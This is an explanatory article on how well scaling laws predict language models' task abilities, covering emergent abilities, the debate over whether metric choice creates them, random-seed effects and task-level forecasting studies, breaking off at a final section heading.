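# Predicting which new tasks language models will solve, and whether their composed skills develop gradually

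## What do scaling laws, emergent abilities and composed skills mean?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a bigger model will improve at that prediction, but they are much worse at forecasting which new tasks it will be able to do, such as adding three-digit numbers or writing a working program. Research on this gap draws on studies of scaling, which examine how performance changes as models and their training data grow, and studies of composition, which examine whether a model can combine its separate skills in a task it has not seen.

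### Training and loss

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through the text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify only this learning procedure. They don't program in the fact that the verb "bring" needs an object, but trained models learn it.

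Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for a single token is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For example, the error is 0.69 if q was 50% and 4.61 if q was 1%.

Post-training comes afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples its own answers, a checker tests each one, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used both methods on small programming exercises such as inserting a number into a list. For fine-tuning, a program wrote out worked solutions for the model to imitate. For reinforcement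 learning, the checker compared only the final list with the correct one and gave a reward of one for a match and zero otherwise. The model gets the reward however it reaches the right list, but when every sampled answer is wrong, training has no success to reinforce.

### The standard loss law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss or accuracy as a function of compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), parameters or data. The usual one for loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

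L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never wholly predictable. The term in N is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the term in D is the extra loss from training it for a finite time on a finite sample. Each term shrinks as a power law, which means that every doubling of N or D cuts its term by a fixed fraction.

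*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the constants of the 2022 fit as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces the data term by about 18%. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.08 and its data term is 0.16, which gives a predicted loss of about 1.94 when added to E. Gopher, an earlier model with a similar compute budget, has 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its terms are 0.05 and 0.25, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.09. This trade-off is the reasoning behind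 the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

These figures illustrate the formula and are not precise estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the published fit matched the data poorly, partly because rounding the constants had biased the predictions. The broad result has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the ratio of 20 to 1 was much the same whichever count they used. The 2022 form is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), but a modified law in *Skaling* (2026) had lower errors in most of that paper's comparisons.

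### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas accuracy is the share of questions on a particular task that a model gets right, and loss only loosely predicts accuracy. The formula puts Chinchilla and Gopher only 0.06 apart in loss, yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The loss law could not have predicted the score or the improvement. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that such laws predict how much a model improves with more compute, but not which skills it acquires or in which order.

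Emergent abilities are the hardest cases for a forecaster. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it but smaller models don't, and the trend in the smaller models would not have predicted it. Its standard example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then their scores rose sharply. LaMDA models' scores did so only at 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the models and their training as well as on the task.

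Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that Wei and colleagues' definition of "emergent" is the most common in the academic literature. They also found that people use the word for anything a model picks up in pretraining without explicit instruction, and that some complexity scientists would reserve it for abilities with an identifiable internal mechanism. Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that they come from the way researchers score the answers, while *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that they are real.

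The pre-emergence range lies below the threshold, where every model scores at chance or near zero. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the range above the threshold, where scores already rise smoothly and forecasts can be very accurate. If scores are flat in the pre-emergence range, the next larger model may succeed, or no model ever may. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, then scored above chance without any major change of architecture.

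### Skills and their combination

A skill is a reusable operation that a task requires, such as turning a verb into its gerund (write → writing) or putting a word into capitals (writing → WRITING). A composite task requires two or more skills, with the output of one feeding another, so a test that shows "write" and expects "WRITING" is composite. Liu and colleagues built 38 composite tasks by chaining operations, alongside 53 simple ones. They defined these skills themselves and don't claim that a model internally forms the gerund and then capitalises it. The model may well produce WRITING some other way.

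Composition depth is the number of dependent skill applications between the input and the answer, which is two for WRITING. He and colleagues give an example of depth three, which starts from the list [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes position 0, then inserts 5 at position 1. Counting positions from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3], and a mistake in the first operation carries into the other two. Capitalising twenty unrelated words takes twenty applications of a skill but has a depth of one, because no application depends on another.

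Depth matters because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) treats a composite task as a chain of T functions, each drawn from a fixed stock of skills. With ten skills and a depth of five, there are 10^5, or 100,000, possible chains. Nobody can train a model separately on each, so to cover them all, a model has to learn the skills and some general way of joining them.

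A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. On the gerund task, the model would first write "writing" and could then read that word to produce "WRITING", instead of holding it internally. Among the models that Wei and colleagues surveyed in 2022, prompting for such steps beat direct answers on mathematical word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

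Models also give different answers when sampled repeatedly, and for this researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The measure became standard in tests of program writing, where *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counted a sample as correct if it passed a set of unit tests. To estimate it, one draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and works out how likely a random choice of k samples is to contain at least one of them. *PythonSaga* (2024) writes out the estimate for a single problem as

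pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 samples out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. A high pass@k at large k therefore shows that a right answer is somewhere within the model's reach. It does not show that the model will give that answer on a single try, or recognise it among the wrong ones.

### The all-or-nothing score

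Many tests use an all-or-nothing score, which counts an answer only if every part of it is right. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p, and that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one does not change the odds at another. The chance of getting the first two right is then p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and

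P(all n steps right) = p^n

For 20 steps, p = 0.90 gives about 12%, p = 0.95 gives 36% and p = 0.99 gives 82%.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Raising the success rate per step, p, from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore multiplies success on the 20-step task almost sevenfold. To succeed half the time, a model needs a p of about 0.966 for 20 steps and about 0.993 for 100. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same result in terms of the error rate per step, ε = 1 − p. Success equals (1 − ε)^n, which is never more than e^(−εn), so at a fixed error rate it decays exponentially with the number of steps. The rule applies whenever all the steps must be right, whether or not they depend on one another, so it covers the twenty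 unrelated words as well as a chain of depth twenty.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply the rule to tokens, which connects it to loss. If the loss on a token is −ln(p), then p = e^(−loss), and an answer of L tokens is entirely correct with probability of about p^L. They say that the independence assumption is not true and use the formula as an approximation. Without independence, the success rates of individual steps only set bounds on how often all the steps succeed. By the bounds in *Odds Law* (2026), 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time will all succeed between 80% and 99% of the time, while for 20 steps at 95% the range is 0% to 95%. The rule also assumes that no later step corrects an earlier error.

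### Forecasting, combining and small steps

These concepts raise three questions that are easy to confuse. Can anyone forecast an ability before any model shows it? Do models learn to combine skills, or do they only repeat combinations they have seen? Can a model work up to harder problems in small steps, whether by training on easier problems first or by breaking a hard problem into parts while solving it?

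A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. A forecaster might extend an accuracy curve correctly without knowing whether the model combines skills or has memorised the answers. A model might combine skills well and still surprise forecasters, because p^n, the chance of getting all n steps right when each succeeds with probability p, stays near zero until p is high. At p = 0.95, a model that splits a problem into 100 steps will still usually fail, even if it can do every step and knows how they fit together. A model can also have the skills without being able to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues that depends on this distinction. They first trained models on single functions f and g while withholding the combination f(g(x)), then tested whether reinforcement learning could teach it.

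## Why do some abilities seem to appear suddenly?

The jump in three-digit arithmetic is one of many. Wei and colleagues collected cases in 2022 and sorted them into two kinds. The first kind is tasks where a model sees a few solved examples in its prompt and must solve a new problem without further training. The second is techniques, such as writing out a chain of thought, that help large models but don't help small ones, or even worsen their performance.

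For the first kind, the paper plots each model's scores on eight tasks against its training compute. The tasks include transliterating phonetic notation, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute, then rise well above chance. On the MMLU exam, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

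Abilities appear at very different model sizes. Fine-tuning a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition began to help at 40 million parameters, whereas progress on the Word in Context task took 540 billion. The size needed for a given ability can also change. In one study, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 100 billion, but another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different architecture.

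Wei and colleagues suggested that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least that many layers, and that a test of knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts. They also suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps, since an exact-match score on a long answer can hide steady improvement. They doubted that scoring fully explained them, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They then measured loss on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. The loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose scores had not moved, but it did not predict the scale at which scores would jump.

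### The choice of metric

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues made the suspicion about scoring testable. They split emergence into two claims, that an ability goes from absent to present almost at once (sharpness) and that nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens (unpredictability). They proposed that a model's error rate per token falls smoothly with size, and that the jump comes from the formula that converts tokens into a score.

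If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, its accuracy is about p^5, because an answer counts as correct only when all five tokens are right. Token edit distance is the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the correct answer, which is about 5 × (1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while edit distance falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

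They tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement became gradual. They then measured accuracy again on a larger test set, because a small model that gets 0.1% of questions right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. On the larger set, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^n predicts.

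Next they looked for jumps across BIG-Bench as a whole. Berti and colleagues trace the usual measure of a jump to the BIG-Bench study itself, which called it breakthroughness. With the models in order of size, it is

(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring scores)

with a minus sign if the best score comes before the worst. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 60 give 59. Scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 give only 4, because the typical step is as large as any other.

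Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five produced jumps by this measure. In a separate list of jumps that a researcher marked by hand, over 92% occurred under two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and zero otherwise. The 92% would mean less if most of the tasks were also scored with these two metrics, although BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task.

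A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. The researchers took tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped with model size under the multiple choice grade metric, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). The researchers also produced jumps where nobody had reported any. Networks that classify handwritten characters improve steadily with size, but when the researchers counted a success only if a network classified several images in a row correctly, the curve of performance against size turned sharply upward.

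Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quoted Schaeffer as saying that the "mirage" exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes the narrower claim that some previously claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and states that it does not show that language models can't have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

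### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides some of the strongest evidence against the view that sudden jumps come only from the choice of metric. It tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Each model was tested repeatedly, using copies saved about every 43 billion tokens during training. The scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against pretraining loss. A small model with more training did as well as a larger one with less if their losses matched.

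Scores improved from the start on eight of the 12 sets. On MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of math word problems), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The team therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with lower pretraining loss have and models with higher loss lack. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

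To check the metric, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability on the correct option and by the Brier score, and both still showed the threshold. The Brier score did improve before it, which looks like early progress. But a model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

without knowing anything about the question. Until the loss reached the threshold, no model did better than that. A model can approach 0.75 from the wrong side just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. The same caution applies to the LaMDA result, since a smoothly improving Brier score does not by itself show that a small model has any of the ability. The word problems are weaker evidence of a real threshold, because the team scored them by exact match.

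Snell and colleagues also found thresholds on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they used a metric based on probability. The curves in these cases bend more than they jump. In the loss experiment, scores were flat and then climbed gradually. This rise is less abrupt than in some of the 2022 curves, but a forecaster who sees only the flat part would find it just as hard to predict.

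Partial credit may also measure the wrong thing. If a model adds up an invoice and gets one digit wrong, the total is wrong even though the edit distance is only one. Snell and colleagues point out that the metric that matters in many practical and policy settings may itself be discontinuous. After a score has jumped, researchers can often find another scale on which the change looks smooth, but a forecaster has to choose that scale before the jump and know what value on it corresponds to a usable answer.

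### Probability on the wrong options

The 2023 paper recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that continuous metrics are not enough for multiple-choice tests. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and traced how each question's score was calculated.

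The calculation has four stages:

1. The model gives the text of the correct option a log probability, measured against everything it could have written.
2. Exponentiating turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. Accuracy compares the shares and awards one point if the correct option has the largest.

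At each stage, the researchers measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, log probabilities had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The second stage does not change how the models rank, so it does not affect a rank correlation. After the third stage, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Using the Brier score changed the correlations little, and converting to accuracy weakened them further. The stages ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that the researchers checked.

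The score becomes harder to predict at the third stage because that stage brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 2% to 4%. If the probability of the wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, the correct option's share of their combined probability drops from 67% to 44%, and accuracy on that question drops from one to zero. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for those might be achievable.

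This explains why some scores are hard to predict, whether or not they jump, but not why the score on a whole benchmark would stay flat through a hundredfold increase in compute and then rise sharply.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) propose that a flat average score can hide two trends that cancel out. They ran 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives the listed options, so higher is better and zero is perfect.

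On the hardest questions, scores first fell as models grew and then rose. On the easiest questions, they rose, fell, and then rose again. Below the threshold, the two patterns roughly offset each other. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions started their second rise, because both groups were then improving. Wu and Lo found the same patterns, to varying degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks. The continuous score smoothed out the jump in Persian question-answering, but MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic task still showed a sharp rise.

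A larger model can do worse on a hard question if it has learned to answer only a simpler version of it. One MMLU question asks which way, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Small models gave it 18% on average, less than the 25% expected from blind guessing, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation. A model that can answer only the version without the negation will do worse than one that guesses. As models get better at that version, their score on the actual question falls until they can handle the negation too.

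The explanation for the easy questions is more tentative. Wu and Lo compare the pattern to deep double descent, in which error on new data falls as a network grows, rises as it starts to overfit, and falls again at larger sizes. The similar shape of the curves does not by itself show that overfitting caused the dip.

They also used the pattern to forecast accuracy. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, extended both past the threshold, and averaged them. They then converted the average into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question-answering, this method predicted the rise better than an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy.

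This test was done in hindsight, though. Wu and Lo picked the threshold by eye from accuracy curves that already contained the jump, and they chose the shapes of the two fitted curves to suit the patterns they had seen. They also sorted the questions by difficulty, counting a question as hard if the models below the threshold did badly on it. Some questions will be counted as hard only by chance, and other models will tend to score better on them. This could exaggerate the later rise, but it is less obvious how it would produce the earlier fall.

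### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A weakness of all these curves is that they usually include only one training run for each model size. A run's result depends on its random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seed and found that some learned a task while others did not.

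In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that mostly succeeded and one of models that mostly failed. Someone who trains only one model of each size will see a jump if the results move from the lower cluster to the upper one as size increases, and a gentle slope if they stay in the same cluster. On a similar task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues found one seed with an abrupt curve and another with a nearly straight one, although both used the same training recipe.

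Across all runs on addition, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average score among those runs. There was also a real threshold at a smaller size. Successful runs appeared suddenly once a model had three layers or, when the researchers varied width instead, two attention heads per layer (the units that relate tokens to one another). Most runs at that size still failed, so a researcher with only one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed.

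The two clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so they were not caused by using accuracy as the metric. On this point the results contradict the strong version of the metric argument. They also contradict the idea that each ability appears at one particular model size, since a range of sizes produced both successes and failures.

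Averages over many runs can also mislead. In a grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), while a plausible but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore mean that every model applies the rule inconsistently, or that seven in ten always apply it and the rest never do. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models became wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

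The evidence for larger language models is weaker. Training one from scratch dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters. They randomised its last attention layer and output layer, then trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. Versions of a model three times larger all scored around chance or above. The clusters also appeared in the loss. But the 80 versions shared nearly all of their pretraining, and much of the split reflects the format of the answers rather than the knowledge in them, so the result falls far short of showing that separate runs of a large model would divide in the same way.

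### Sharpness without unpredictability, and the reverse

A sharp change can be easy to forecast. Suppose that the loss per token on a 20-token answer halves with every tenfold increase in model size, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Under the rule for all-or-nothing scores, the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−20 × loss), which gives 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%. On a test of 50 questions, the first two models would probably get none or one right, and the next two would seem to have acquired the ability suddenly. A forecaster could have predicted the later scores from the first two models' losses, if the trend continued and errors on different tokens were independent. Snell and colleagues predicted some real thresholds by taking models that still scored at chance and fine-tuning them on the task.

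A smooth change can be hard to forecast. The Brier score is continuous, yet on multiple-choice questions it tracked compute much less closely than the log probability of the correct answer did. The random-seed results add another difficulty. If the share of successful runs rises steadily from 30% to 70% as models grow, a developer can extend that trend to forecast the odds at the next size, but still can't know in advance whether a single run at that size will succeed.

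## How reliably does a scaling law predict a given task?

When small models already score above chance on a task, forecasters can extend the trend to larger models. They can fit a curve to accuracy directly, but many researchers predict loss first and then estimate accuracy from it, because loss follows a well-tested formula and models with equal loss tend to get similar scores.

### Loss first, then accuracy

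Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They fitted one formula for validation loss, which is loss on text that the model did not train on, and another for the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

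Fitting the error formula gives the constants ε, k and γ. A very weak model has an error rate near ε, and the rate falls as loss falls. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the formula becomes the rule for all-or-nothing scores. To forecast a larger model's error rate, one predicts its loss and puts that into the formula.

Researchers used smaller models, which took a twentieth of the compute, to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks. Their predictions were within 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene, they were off by between 26% and 82% of the true error rate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so an accurate prediction of the average is weak evidence of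 accuracy on any one task. Predicting the average also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the 0.05% prediction error grew to 10.6%. The researchers had also chosen the 17 tasks from a pool of 46 because a 154-million-parameter model could beat chance on each by at least 10 points.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict individual tasks. Their "ladder" has 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four lengths of training for each size. The ladder cost about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an openly released family. For each task they fitted the standard loss law to the loss on the correct answers, measured per byte of text. They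 then fitted an S-shaped curve from this task loss, L, to accuracy. For MMLU the two formulas are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

The smaller OLMo 2 model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 0.21 and its data term is 0.09, so L is 0.75 and the predicted accuracy is about 52%. The model scored about 49%. Most of that gap comes from rounding the constants, because the unrounded fit missed by 0.6 points.

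The full results vary a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Miss for the 7B model (points) | Miss for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social common sense) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
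| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 10.4 | 11.1 |

On the two ARC tests, the loss formula predicted too high a loss, which made the accuracy forecast too low. Even an error of 0.02 in the loss moves the forecast for the 7B model by about 1.6 points on the fitted MMLU curve, and at the steepest part of HellaSwag's curve the same error moves it by nearly 5. Chance also affects scores on short tests. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a model that scores around 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, apart from any forecasting error.

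Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying unpredictable tasks in advance by checking how much the loss of the largest ladder model fluctuates near the end of its training. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve for the 7B model. But without Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. The team also considered Winogrande and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, too noisy to include in the main results, which therefore leave out two of the harder tasks to predict.

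The forecasts also depend on the question's format. They apply when researchers compare the model's loss on the text of each option and take the option with the lowest loss as its answer. When the prompt lists the options and the model must reply with a letter, the small models score at chance, so their scores can't be used to fit the accuracy curve. In that format, the team could forecast MMLU only by using early copies of the target models, which required running a quarter to a half of their training.

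### Fitting accuracy directly

Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy from model size and training data with a single formula. It puts A/N^α + B/D^β + E into the S-shaped curve without requiring that sum to match any measured loss. This did worse on four of the eight tasks, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not change with model size. They also report an average error of more than 30 points. An average that high, with worse results on only half the tasks, suggests that some of the fits failed badly.

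Predicting accuracy through loss helps partly because it provides more data. A half-trained model still has a loss and an accuracy, so the team could fit the accuracy curve to about 1,400 saved copies. They had only the 16 finished models for fitting the direct formula's seven constants.

It is less clear which loss to use. Loss on general web text predicted both ARC tests better than task loss did, but for the 13B model it did worse on all six other tasks. A third measure, which also accounted for the wrong options, improved the accuracy curve on average, but it varied so little that tiny errors in it became large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. On MMLU, the final forecasts missed by 9 and 10 points.

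### Pooling public models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 models that other developers had already released, instead of training a ladder. Such models are hard to put on one curve because some families perform much better than others with the same compute.

Ruan and colleagues describe each model by its position on a few shared dimensions of ability. In their scaling law, more compute moves models in a family along these dimensions at a rate that depends on how efficient the family is. A model's position then determines its score on a given task, and this relationship is the same for every family. If one family needs three times as much compute as another to reach the same position, the law predicts the same scores for both at that position. Ruan and colleagues used the law to predict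 GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, from its results on simpler tests. They also report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from small models.

The method requires no new training and covers many more designs than one laboratory could try. It is less useful to a developer who wants to predict how a particular recipe will perform at a larger size, because the forecast depends on the recipe's efficiency, and a new recipe has no record from which to estimate that. Bhagia and colleagues similarly say that pooling model families makes a related method's predictions less accurate for any specific family.

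### How many tasks follow a law

These studies show that some tasks are predictable, but not how common such tasks are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' results for all 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified.

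The other 28 failed in one of five ways:

- **Inverse:** scores got worse as loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores changed direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** scores showed no clear relationship with loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores followed an S-shaped curve, with a sharp rise that is hard to foresee from the flat part.

Other methods might forecast some of the tasks outside the 39%. A breakthrough task fails this test because its curve bends, but the S-shaped formula in the ladder study might fit it well if some of the small models had already begun to improve. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how their plots looked and gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so someone else might sort a few of them differently. The models were also small by current standards, and Gadre and colleagues note that theirs scored close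 to chance on MMLU. With a larger set of models, some trendless tasks might become predictable.

Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from another project and found that some scaled differently in the two. BoolQ had no trend in the other project's results, because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss, but showed one across the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' data. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean law in the other project's, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. A developer therefore can't rely on published results to tell whether a task is predictable, because the law has to hold in the developer's own setup.

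### Equal loss and equal ability

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. According to the summary in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. The 2026 study found the same pattern in its own small models on several multiple-choice tests, but it makes the slightly weaker claim that models with equal loss have a similar spread of scores, so individual runs may still differ.

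This is compatible with the 39% figure. Suppose that accuracy on some task rises, dips and rises again as loss falls. Two models with a loss of 2.5 will score about the same on it, but a developer can't predict the score at a loss of 2.3 by extending a line through the scores at losses above 2.5. Equal loss means that two models are at the same point on the curve, but it can't be used to predict where the curve goes next. It is still enough to compare two architectures, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the abilities that come with that loss with less compute, whatever those turn out to be.

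The relationship between loss and ability changes when the training data change, because loss is an average over a particular body of text. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two large text collections. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without making the model better at continuing everyday scenes, which HellaSwag tests, so a C4 model with the same loss on code is probably stronger in other ways. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection seemed better.

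### Laws from very small models

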